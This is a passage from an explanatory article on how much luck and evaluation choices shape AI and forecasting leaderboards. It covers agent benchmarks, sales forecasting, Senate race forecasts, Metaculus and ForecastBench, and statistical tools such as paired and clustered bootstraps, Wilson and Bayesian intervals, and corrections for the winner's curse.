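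Some of the low numbers reflect a lack of data more than evidence that scaffolds change how models rank. Each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and on USACO only one of 13 models ran in more than one. The leaderboard therefore provides almost no evidence on whether USACO's two scaffolds favor different models, and the estimate there depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. Online-Mind2Web has better data, since 10 of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings there at only 0.15, but the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58.

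High reliability for whole systems doesn't show which of two closely ranked systems is better either. Reliability is measured across all the systems, so large differences between good and bad scaffolds can push it close to 1 even if the top two systems are tied. The same is true of models. Hardy and colleagues found that many pairs of adjacent models were almost as likely to be ranked in one order as the other.

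### Spending the same budget on more benchmarks

Many people want to know which model is best at agentic work in general. For that purpose, an advantage on one benchmark is also noise, and more benchmarks reduce it. Hardy and colleagues therefore analyzed the nine benchmarks together. With their average estimates and a single scaffold, the formula becomes approximately

reliability = 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.13 + 0.57/b + 4.06/n)

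where b is the number of benchmarks and n is the total number of tasks. The 0.13 comes from models that suit the scaffold in general, the 0.57 from advantages tied to particular benchmarks, and the 4.06 from single tasks and attempts.

| Tasks for each model | Noise variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 450 from one benchmark | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited, from one benchmark | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 50 from each of nine benchmarks | 0.20 | 0.75 |

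Hardy and colleagues' full calculation, which also accounts for uncertainty in the estimates, gives an increase from 0.44 to 0.75 for the same task budget. This helps with broad comparisons, but a company that only wants a coding agent gains little from adding web-browsing tasks, even if they make the general ranking more reliable.

Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues repeatedly ranked the models using 15 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark, at about 18% of the cost. These rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking. The same model came first in 83% of the samples, so a cheap evaluation can reproduce most of the ranking and still sometimes have a different model in first place.

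They also estimated each model's general ability after adjusting for benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds. Rankings by this estimate had a mean rank correlation of 0.79 with four outside benchmarks, compared with 0.46 for rankings by average score. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

### One set of business data, different winners

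Evaluators of forecasting methods make similar choices. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) tested 25 methods, including neural networks and large pretrained forecasting models, on 67 months of sales data from Field Nation, a marketplace for technical repair work. They kept the data fixed and changed one evaluation choice at a time. Their baseline was the company's own method, which takes the figure for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent growth.

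The largest change came from forecasting individual customers instead of the whole market. The baseline ranked second of 19 methods for total sales, and no method was significantly better. For 1,887 individual customers, it ranked 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. When both comparisons used the same 19 methods and the same forecast dates, the baseline still fell from second to 17th.

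Customers' ups and downs mostly cancel out in the total. It typically moves by 7% of its average level in a month, compared with 32% for the median customer, so almost any sensible method can forecast it reasonably well. A few large accounts did not cause the baseline's collapse. Islam and Mohammed bootstrapped the set of customers 2,000 times, and the baseline came 23rd in 1,992 of the samples.

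The reversal is real, but both rankings may be correct. Forecasting a company's total sales and forecasting each customer's purchases are different tasks, and the change replaces the items as well as the scoring. A reader could still choose the wrong method from a leaderboard that isn't labeled with the task it tests.

The significance test for the total used 126 forecast errors, while the test for individual customers used 66,068 and so could detect much smaller differences. Islam and Mohammed then averaged the customers' results within each month, which left only 25 data points. All 19 methods were still significantly better than the baseline, so the large sample alone doesn't explain the baseline's poor result.

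Another decision was whether to score single-number forecasts or ranges. Islam and Mohammed used the same procedure to build ranges around each method's forecasts, then penalized ranges that were too wide or missed the outcome. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.39 overall and 0.02 for customers who bought only occasionally. The method with the best single-number forecasts ranked 11th on its ranges.

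Both authors work for Field Nation, and outsiders can't check the private sales data. But their results reflect badly on the company's own method, and they repeated the main test on public Walmart sales data. There, a similar baseline ranked first of seven methods for total sales and last for individual products in individual stores. The difference between the rankings for ranges and for single-number forecasts mostly disappeared (their correlation was 0.89). On Australian tourism data, where the individual series were already smooth, the baseline again fell from first to last, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better.

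Islam and Mohammed also describe a mistake in their own evaluation code. The company has a rule that picks methods for each customer based on past performance, and their first analysis found that it did much worse than always using the baseline. The rule looked worse than it was because they had divided its errors by a smaller number than they used for the other methods. After they corrected this, the rule achieved 55% of the improvement possible from choosing the best method for each forecast with hindsight.

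## Observing live forecasting leaderboards

Islam and Mohammed could score the same sales records under many different rules. But the organizers of a live forecasting contest ask about events that haven't happened yet and get only one set of outcomes. Nobody can rerun an election to see how often each candidate would win, so anyone judging the role of luck has to work from the forecasts and the scores.

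### Sixteen Senate races

Good Judgment is a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate track records. After the November 2026 US midterm elections, it compared their forecasts for 16 Senate races with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. A Polymarket contract pays a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 43 cents implies a chance of about 43%. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, based on probabilities from the day before the election.

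The gap of 0.015 per race totals 0.24 over 16 races. Good Judgment published both probabilities for five races, all won by the Democrat, which is enough to calculate how much each of those races contributed.

| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' advantage | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 | 39% |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 | 24% |
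| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 | 19% |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 | 15% |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 | 8% |
| Alaska | about 68% | about 73% | −0.033 | −14% |

The Alaska probabilities are reconstructed from Good Judgment's post, which gave scores for both possible results because the race was still undecided. If a forecaster gives a candidate probability f of winning, the Brier score for that race is 2f − 1 higher if the candidate loses than if the candidate wins. The superforecasters' average score over 16 races would have been 0.022 higher if the Democrat, Mary Peltola, had lost. Multiplying by 16 gives a difference of 0.35 for the Alaska race, so f was about 68%. The same calculation gives about 73% for Polymarket.

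The Associated Press called the race for Mary Peltola on 17 November (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), so the lower pair of scores is the correct one. A win for the Republican, Dan Sullivan, in this one race of 16 would have raised both averages by more than a quarter, to 0.108 and 0.130. The ranking would have stayed the same, with the superforecasters' lead widening from 0.015 to 0.022.

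Iowa mattered more for the ranking because it was the only race where the two sources favored different candidates. If the Democrat had lost there, the superforecasters' lead would have shrunk to about 0.004. A loss in Ohio would have cut it to about 0.001, which is within rounding error of a tie. If any two of Iowa, Ohio and Michigan had gone the other way, Polymarket would have been ahead.

MacKay's formula for the luck in a gap shows roughly how easily that could have happened. Suppose the true probability in each race was halfway between the two forecasts, so neither source had an edge. If the races were independent, luck in the six races in the table alone would produce a gap with a standard deviation of about 0.010. If a single national swing decided all the races, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.016, slightly more than the gap itself, because the superforecasters gave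 the Democrat a higher chance in five of the six. Democrats had a very good night, ending with 56 seats. The result is therefore mild evidence that the superforecasters were better, and nearly as good evidence that they leaned toward the party that did well.

The choice of date also affected how much each race contributed. A week earlier, the superforecasters gave the Democrat in Kansas a 52% chance, compared with 38% on Polymarket. With those forecasts, Kansas would have contributed 0.154, which is more than Iowa did and about eight times what Kansas contributed on the eve of the election.

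Scoring by betting profits would have made the result depend most on yet another race, South Carolina. Betting a dollar on the Democrat at Polymarket's price in each of the first five races would have earned $5.74, half of it from South Carolina, where the superforecasters thought the Democrat would probably lose. A winning bet at 26 cents earns a profit of almost three times the stake, while one at 75 cents earns a third of the stake. Rankings by profit therefore depend heavily on whether a few long shots win.

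### Professionals against bots

Sixteen races is a very small sample. FutureEval, Metaculus's series of forecasting tournaments for AI systems, has about 100 questions per season on which bots and people compete directly. The people are a team of ten "Pros", whom Metaculus selects for their records on its platform. They compete against the combined forecasts of the ten best bots.

For each question, Metaculus calculates

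head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / h)

where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to what actually happened. The score is negative when the Pros did better. Like the Peer score, it is a difference in log scores, so shared difficulty cancels out.

To avoid the winner's curse, Metaculus picks the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions that the Pros never see.

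| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap was 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a gap of about 0.08 standard errors, so the standard error must have been roughly 3.2 points. The summer interval in the table is based on this estimate, which also fits Wilson's p-value of 0.784 for the change between spring and summer.

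A gap this small could come from one question. Over 100 questions, 0.26 points per question adds up to 26 points. The Pros would lead by that much if they gave the actual outcome of one question 65%, the bots gave it 50%, and the teams tied on every other question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.26 points, Metaculus would need nearly 120,000 questions with the same amount of variation.

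The spring gap was larger, but its standard error was only 1.8 points. If the summer contest also had about 100 questions, the variance from question to question roughly tripled. The teams may have disagreed more in general, but a single question would be enough to explain the increase if one team gave the actual outcome 14 times the probability that the other did, such as 42% against 3%.

In spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, but the two teams were statistically tied on average score because many of the bots' wins were larger. If each team were equally likely to win each question, the Pros would win that often less than 1% of the time. Their higher win rate doesn't show that they were better forecasters, since under a log score a slightly overconfident team would also win more often but lose by larger margins.

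The type of question mattered too. Bots trailed by 2.5 points on the 63 yes/no questions and by 5.0 on the nine multiple-choice questions, but led by 3.5 on the 27 numerical questions. If those averages held, a contest with about 45% numerical questions, instead of 27%, would have ended in a tie. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups, and in the second quarter of 2025 the bots had done worse on all three types.

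The long-run improvement is much better established than the current ranking. The bot team's score rose by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, or about four standard errors. Around 100 questions per season are plenty to detect a change of that size but too few to show which of two nearly equal teams is better.

### Individual places

Individual Pros still hold the top places. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Wilson reports that four did so in summer. These rankings are less certain than the team result because luck can change the order of many more competitors. In spring, when each competitor was compared with everyone else, the best Pro averaged 25.3 points and the best bot 20.5, and the intervals around both averages were at least 12 points wide.

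Some rankings depend on how the organizers treat unanswered questions. Metaculus ranks competitors by the sum of their scores, so a bot with a positive average gains by answering more questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions also given to the Pros and finished 15th. By average score, it would have been fifth among the top 20. Ranking by total score is reasonable because a high average over a few questions is often luck. The interval around this bot's average ran from 11 to 35.

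Metaculus also gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are likely to be related. When its analysts removed the weights from the questions used to select the bot team, the same ten bots qualified, but the eighth and tenth swapped places.

Another comparison in the same tournament gave much stronger evidence. Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt, each in a standard version and a version that reasons for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight pairs. If neither version were better, that would happen once in 256 times, assuming the pairs were independent. They aren't fully independent, because all the models answered the same questions, but eight results in one direction are still more persuasive than any single gap on that leaderboard. For example, the top model, GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort, led the second by 2.4 points, but the 95% interval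 for its average score was more than 8 points wide.

### Why hard questions don't decide the order

Forecasting questions usually differ in difficulty far more than models differ in skill. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) asked seven models to forecast 40 resolved questions from the prediction market Manifold, first without any background and then with three increasingly detailed briefings. The question accounted for 85.2% of the variance in the final forecasts' Brier scores, and the model accounted for 0.5%.

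Difficulty that all the models share doesn't affect their order when they answer the same questions, so its large share of the variance doesn't show that the ranking is almost pure luck. Only the remaining 14.3% of the variance can change the order. This part includes questions that suit one model better than another and random differences between attempts.

A reliability formula like the one Hardy and colleagues applied to agents shows how much this matters. If all models answer the same n questions, the reliability of the ranking is V(model) / [V(model) + V(rest)/n]. If each model answers its own random set of n questions, the variance between questions no longer cancels out, so it has to be added to V(rest). The table applies both versions to the variance shares that Jenkins and Cardei report.

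| Questions | Share from questions | Share from models | Reliability, same 40 questions | Reliability, separate sets of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main test | 85.2% | 0.5% | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Manifold, earlier test | 87% | 0.8% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| ForecastBench | 77% | 3.2% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| ACLED (counts of conflict events) | 61% | 7.5% | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Unlike in the main test, the model that wrote the briefings for the other three tests had information about how the questions had turned out, which made those briefings more helpful than real research would be.

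Questions account for most of the variance in every row, yet the reliability with shared questions ranges from mediocre to good. The numbers are rough. Jenkins and Cardei caution that seven models are barely enough to estimate the models' share of the variance, and a change in that share from 0.5% to 1% would raise the first reliability from 0.58 to 0.74. The disadvantage of using separate questions is clearer. At the shares in the main test, a reliability of 0.9 would take about 260 shared questions or about 1,800 separate ones per model.

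### Fifty-seven human questions

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions. Each round has 250 "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics, and 250 "market" questions from forecasting platforms. New systems keep entering and answering new questions, but the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. The benchmark adjusts for question difficulty to put the AI systems and superforecasters on the same leaderboard.

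The overall score is the plain average of a system's dataset score and its market score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' score rests on 521 resolved dataset questions and 57 resolved market questions. Each market question therefore counts for 0.88% of their overall score, about nine times as much as each dataset question (0.10%). If all the questions counted equally, the market questions would make up 10% of the score instead of half.

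There is a reasonable case for equal weights. Market questions are often about one-off events that call for judgment, and without the weighting, the automatically generated questions would dominate the score. However, half of the human score then depends on a set of questions slightly more than half the size of one season of FutureEval's contest between Pros and bots.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute's one-sided tests of whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters overall gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from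 xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

A high p-value means that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but with so few human questions they are also compatible with a wide range of differences in accuracy. Dominus calculated bootstrap intervals that show this range for the market questions. Each score in this table is a forecaster's average squared error minus that of the market price on the same questions, so a negative score means the forecaster was more accurate than the market.

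| | Score relative to the market | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047. Because the two answered different questions, their errors don't cancel out, and the standard error of the gap is about 0.012. The 95% interval runs from a Cassi lead of about 0.029 to a superforecaster lead of about 0.020. A superforecaster lead of that size would be almost a quarter of their Brier score, which was 0.083 on 57 questions. "Parity" is a fair description of the best estimate, but the data are also consistent with a sizable lead for either side. Even if Cassi answered an unlimited number of questions, the interval would still extend about 0.017 either way because of the uncertainty in the superforecasters' score.

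The outcome of a single human question could reverse the order. Suppose the superforecasters differed from the market price by 14 percentage points on one of the 57 questions. If that question had resolved the other way, their average score relative to the market would have changed by 2 × 0.14 / 57, or 0.0049, slightly more than Cassi's lead.

The Forecasting Research Institute stated most of these limits itself. It wrote in its post that many of the intervals overlap substantially, that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

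### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published about a week later, argued that the human baseline was out of date and had never shown what superforecasters could do at their best. The superforecasters had mostly worked alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already said that they faced many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each question. The company normally assigns at least 16.

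Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but these weaknesses are real. They limit the claim to parity with a particular group working under particular conditions. Neither the weaknesses nor any reanalysis of the leaderboard can show how a full team would have done on the same questions.

Good Judgment also objects to market questions such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can look up the relevant statistics, so these resemble dataset questions more than the unusual political and business questions its clients ask. This objection concerns the ranking's usefulness rather than its accuracy, since Cassi could be better on ForecastBench's questions and worse on those Good Judgment's clients ask.

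The company also cited Metaculus, saying that the site's Pros had led the bots in every contest "by a large margin". That fairly describes most of the contests in 2024 and 2025, but not those in spring or summer 2026.

Good Judgment's best evidence of instability came from ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which lists new systems early and uses only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters there. By mid-April, Good Judgment found that three of them had slipped below the superforecasters as more questions resolved, and it called the earlier result noise in a small sample. The Forecasting Research Institute maintains that the board's early rankings are robust, and by July it counted 17 systems above the superforecasters.

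Both can be right about their own question. A leaderboard can keep nearly the same order while several systems near a given threshold cross it. Three reversals among four systems suggest that those systems were close to the threshold. Seventeen systems above it are harder to explain by luck in the AI scores alone, but all 17 are compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky on their dataset questions, all 17 comparisons would be skewed in the AI systems' favor.

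### What the market price contributes

Each market question on ForecastBench includes the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and both the AI systems and the superforecasters could see it. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself reported that GPT-4.5 relied heavily on these prices. Good Judgment recounts that the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

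Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by always copying. On market questions, ForecastBench measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster's published score is then

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + a))

where a is the forecaster's score relative to that price, as in the table of intervals above, and C is the price's average squared error over all market questions. In August 2026, C was 0.0769. Someone who submitted the due-date price every time would have a = 0. The price in the prompt is ten days older and a little less accurate, so copying it gives a = 0.0076.

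| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Market price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |

The last two rows are medians from ForecastBench's runs of its own models, which answer the same questions once with the price and once without. Having the price helped in 29 of 30 such pairs of runs and typically added 15.7 points, more than 15 times the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters. The models barely beat the 50 points that anyone gets by always answering 50% when they didn't have the price, and even with it they did worse than if they had copied it unchanged.

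Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none scored significantly better after correction for the number of tests. The first figure is somewhat overstated because the test compared each entry with the due-date price, which was more accurate than the price in the prompt. On the published ForecastBench leaderboard, 88% of entries scored no better than the due-date price, and 75% scored no better than the price in the prompt.

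Only Cassi and the superforecasters appear to beat the market when each entry is tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that it is fair to skip the correction for multiple comparisons for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference from the start, but it is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it ranked first on largely the same market questions. Dominus's own calculation is another reason for caution, since we would expect about two of the roughly 90 entries that did not clearly lose to the market to appear to beat it even if none had a real edge.

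The analysis ruled out the mix of questions as an explanation for the superforecasters' result. Forecasters of all kinds do better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so a set with many uncertain questions could have improved the superforecasters' score. But when Dominus reweighted the questions to match the whole pool, their score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

The superforecasters' Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their score relative to the market hadn't changed. The newer questions in the pool were harder for the market, which raised C by 37% and lowered everyone's index. Since C is the same for every forecaster, the increase can't have caused Cassi to overtake the superforecasters. The lead changed because Cassi joined the main leaderboard. New systems wait 50 days before joining, and Cassi first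 appeared above the superforecasters on 29 June, exactly 50 days after the date in its entry's name.

How that competitor uses market prices is unknown. A forecast close to the market price may come from copying the price in the prompt, looking up a newer one, or reasoning independently to the same answer. Even a high rate of near-matches is hard to interpret, because half the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecast will be close. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market's accuracy and wrote in its rationale that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

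The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If people and AI systems answer the same questions on the same dates, question difficulty will cancel out when their scores are compared, as it does in FutureEval. Measuring what each side adds to the market would also require asking the same forecasters the same questions with and without the market price, which ForecastBench has so far done only with its own models.

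## Testing resampled intervals, rank ranges and tiers

Dominus calculated the intervals for ForecastBench with a bootstrap, which redraws items from existing results. It needs no new runs and works for almost any kind of score.

### The paired bootstrap

Take A and B, the invented systems that solve 396 and 392 of 500 tasks. To bootstrap the gap between them, an evaluator

1. draws 500 tasks at random from the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all;
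2. calculates the gap on the drawn tasks from both systems' recorded results;
3. repeats this 10,000 times; and
4. sorts the 10,000 gaps and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%.

The remaining range is the 95% interval. For A and B, it runs from B ahead by 1.6 points to A ahead by 3.2, and B leads in about 24% of the resamples. The paired standard error gives almost the same interval, so the bootstrap adds little for a plain average over many independent items. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the score or the sampling scheme is complicated.

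A paired bootstrap compares two systems on the same resampled tasks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compared a new harness for AI-generated user interfaces with three existing ones, using nine models and 300 tasks. In each of 10,000 resamples, every harness and model got the same tasks, and the three sessions recorded for each task stayed together. The new harness led its closest rival by 4.5 points on pass@3, with an interval from 2.4 to 6.6, so the lead is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks.

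Separate error bars can hide a difference that a paired bootstrap makes obvious. Suppose forecaster G gives the actual outcome 90% on 50 questions and 60% on another 50, while H always gives it one percentage point less. G's Brier score is 0.0850 and H's is 0.0901. The 95% interval for G's score runs from about 0.070 to 0.100 and H's from 0.075 to 0.105, so the two mostly overlap. But G scores better on every question, and therefore in every resample. The paired interval for the gap runs from 0.0045 to 0.0057.

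Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *AIA Forecaster* for using a paired bootstrap to test their AI forecasting system. They subtracted the average difference in Brier scores from each question's difference, to imitate two equally good forecasters, and drew 10,000 resamples to find out how large a gap chance alone would produce. On one set of ForecastBench questions, their system scored 0.1076. Its lead over OpenAI's o3 (0.1221) had a p-value of 0.0025, and its lead over the superforecasters (0.1110) had a p-value of 0.15.

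### When one item dominates

A resample of n items omits any particular item with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 37% for all but the smallest benchmarks. If one item decides the ranking, more than a third of the resamples therefore omit by chance the same item that a worst-case deletion would remove.

C and D, the forecasters who answered 50 questions under the log score, are such a case. D was slightly better on 49 questions, but C won because D gave a probability of only 0.1% to the outcome of the last one. The result of each resample depends entirely on how often that question appears in it.

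| Copies of the last question | Share of resamples | Average lead per question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | D by 0.05 |
| 1 | 37% | C by 0.04 |
| 2 | 19% | C by 0.13 |
| 3 | 6% | C by 0.23 |
| 4 or more | 2% | C by 0.32 or more |

The 95% interval runs from D ahead by 0.05 to C ahead by 0.23, but the resampled gap takes only four values in that range. A plot of the resampled gaps will show separate spikes instead of a single hump, so plotting them is a simple way to spot a dominant item.

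Large misses can also outweigh many small wins in a much bigger benchmark. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, Alur and colleagues report a 77% win rate for their system against the market price. Its average Brier score was still worse, at 0.1258 compared with the market's 0.1106 (p = 0.057).

The bootstrap fails more seriously if the benchmark contains no disastrous miss. Without the last question, D would lead C by exactly 0.054 in every resample, and the interval would have no width. D's extra confidence improves its expected score only if such misses occur on fewer than about 1.2% of questions. After 49 questions without a miss, the true rate could still be as high as 6% at 95% confidence, and ruling out anything above 1.2% would take about 260 questions without one. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026), a test of how models choose physics experiments, likewise warns that an interval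 from 0 to 0 in its own results does not establish that the true rate is zero.

### Items that come in groups

The bootstrap and the ordinary standard error both assume that items are independent. When several questions concern the same passage or software project, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. For the gap between two systems, it is

clustered standard error = √( Σ over groups of [ Σ within the group of (dᵢ − gap) ]² ) / n

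The formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them. If a group's items all favor the same system, their deviations accumulate and the standard error grows. If every group has just one item, the formula reduces to the ordinary paired one.

This can matter a lot for systems like E and F, whose 3-point gap came from 15 tasks. If all tasks are independent, the standard error of the gap is 0.76 points, so E leads by almost four standard errors. If those 15 tasks all came from one software project and every other task stood alone, the clustered standard error would be 2.9 points, and E would lead by about one.

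Of Miller's three cases, DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, showed the largest effect, with a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one. Because the number of items needed grows with the square of the standard error, those 9,622 questions measure a score about as precisely as 1,030 independent ones would. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

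The equivalent bootstrap resamples whole groups of items. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rip currents in beach footage, resamples its 71 videos instead of individual frames, because models tend to succeed or fail on a whole video.

Resampling whole groups works poorly when there are few groups. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small math model on sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which creates many variants of each problem from a template. Qiu varied the number of templates and checked how often 95% intervals contained the model's score on the whole pool.

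| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide while the true spread more than tripled. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu drew 40 tasks from only one or two software projects. A bootstrap that resampled projects covered the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one, because resampling a single project always returns the same tasks.

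Data from outside the test can fill this gap. Qiu used such data to estimate ρ, the correlation between items from the same source, and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of items per source. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu used the same model's answers to problems based on 15 other questions. These gave a ρ of about 0.74, so ten variants per template made the interval 2.8 times as wide. For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used the results of ten other systems. The correction raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic's grouped sets and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench Verified. It worked less well for pass@16, where coverage was as low as 76%.

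The correlation between tasks from the same project on SWE-bench Verified was only about 0.04, so grouping is a much smaller problem there. These figures are also for single scores, whereas in a paired comparison grouping widens the interval only if some groups favor one system.

### Intervals for small benchmarks

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either way assumes that average scores would follow a bell curve if evaluators repeatedly drew new items. The central limit theorem guarantees this only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals of this kind contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

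The problem is easiest to see near 0% and 100%. The table gives 95% intervals for a test of 20 questions.

| Correct answers | Usual formula | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The usual formula can give an interval that extends above 100%, and it gives a perfect result on 20 questions an interval of zero width. A bootstrap also gives zero width in that case, because every resample is perfect. A paired interval has zero width if two systems get identical results on every item.

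Bowyer and colleagues recommend the last two columns instead. The Wilson interval, from 1927, contains every true success rate compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each rate implies. The Bayesian interval starts with all success rates equally likely and updates on the results. After s successes in n questions, this gives a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%.

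For small benchmarks with grouped items, they found that only a Bayesian model that includes the correlations came close to the intended coverage. For paired systems, they recommend a Bayesian interval that includes the correlation, but they consider a simpler interval that ignores it to be a reasonable alternative. In *Don’t Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues extend the Bayesian approach to repeated attempts and to grades other than pass or fail.

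The main simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true success rates from the distribution it assumes. In tests with other distributions, its coverage was still generally at least as high as that of the usual formula. Bowyer and colleagues give no minimum number of questions because it depends on the benchmark. At 100 questions the error is fairly mild, with 7.5% of intervals missing the true rate instead of 5%. Ignoring how questions are grouped in a benchmark like DROP causes much larger errors.

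### The winner's curse

Even a good interval around each score doesn't remove the winner's curse. If several systems are about equally good, the chosen tasks usually happened to suit the one in first place, so its score is too high on average. Scores near the bottom of such a group tend to be too low for the same reason.

*SOTA or Luck?* illustrates the size of the effect with two simulated systems that have true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner scores 51.5% on average, but its true rate averages 50.3%, and the worse system wins 43% of the time.

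The ordinary bootstrap can be used to correct a winner's inflated score, but it underestimates the inflation when systems are tied. The method repeats the contest in resamples of the benchmark and measures how much each winner's score exceeds its score on the full benchmark. If two systems are equally good and one leads by luck, every resample is drawn from results that contain this lead, so the same system tends to win again, although it would have only an even chance on new tasks.

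The remedy in *SOTA or Luck?* is an m-out-of-N bootstrap, which draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Smaller resamples are noisier, so an accidental lead affects their results less. The correction for rank k is

correction = √(m/N) × average of (score in the resample − score on the full benchmark)

where the average covers whichever system finishes at rank k in each resample. The factor √(m/N) scales the extra noise back down to that of the full benchmark. The default for m is N to the power of 0.9, which for 500 tasks is 268.

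For two exactly tied systems, a normal approximation shows how far this helps. On average, the observed leader stays ahead in a share of the resamples equal to

1/2 + arctan(√(m/N)) / π

and the correction removes a share of the winner's curse equal to 1/√(1 + m/N).

| Tasks drawn from 500 | Leader stays ahead | Winner's curse removed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (ordinary bootstrap) | 75% | 71% |
| 268 (default) | 70% | 81% |
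| 41 | 59% | 96% |
| Correct value | 50% | 100% |

The simulation agrees closely. With the default, the correction reduced the winner's overstatement by 82%, from 1.23 to 0.22 points. With 41 tasks, it reduced the overstatement by 96%.

Such small resamples work less well when the systems do differ. With true success rates of 50% and 60%, the better system came first in only 81% of resamples of 41 tasks, compared with 97% at the default. The smaller resamples also lowered the winner's score by 0.8 points, although there was almost no winner's curse to correct. The default is a compromise, so its rank probabilities are still somewhat too high for the current leader when the top systems are tied.

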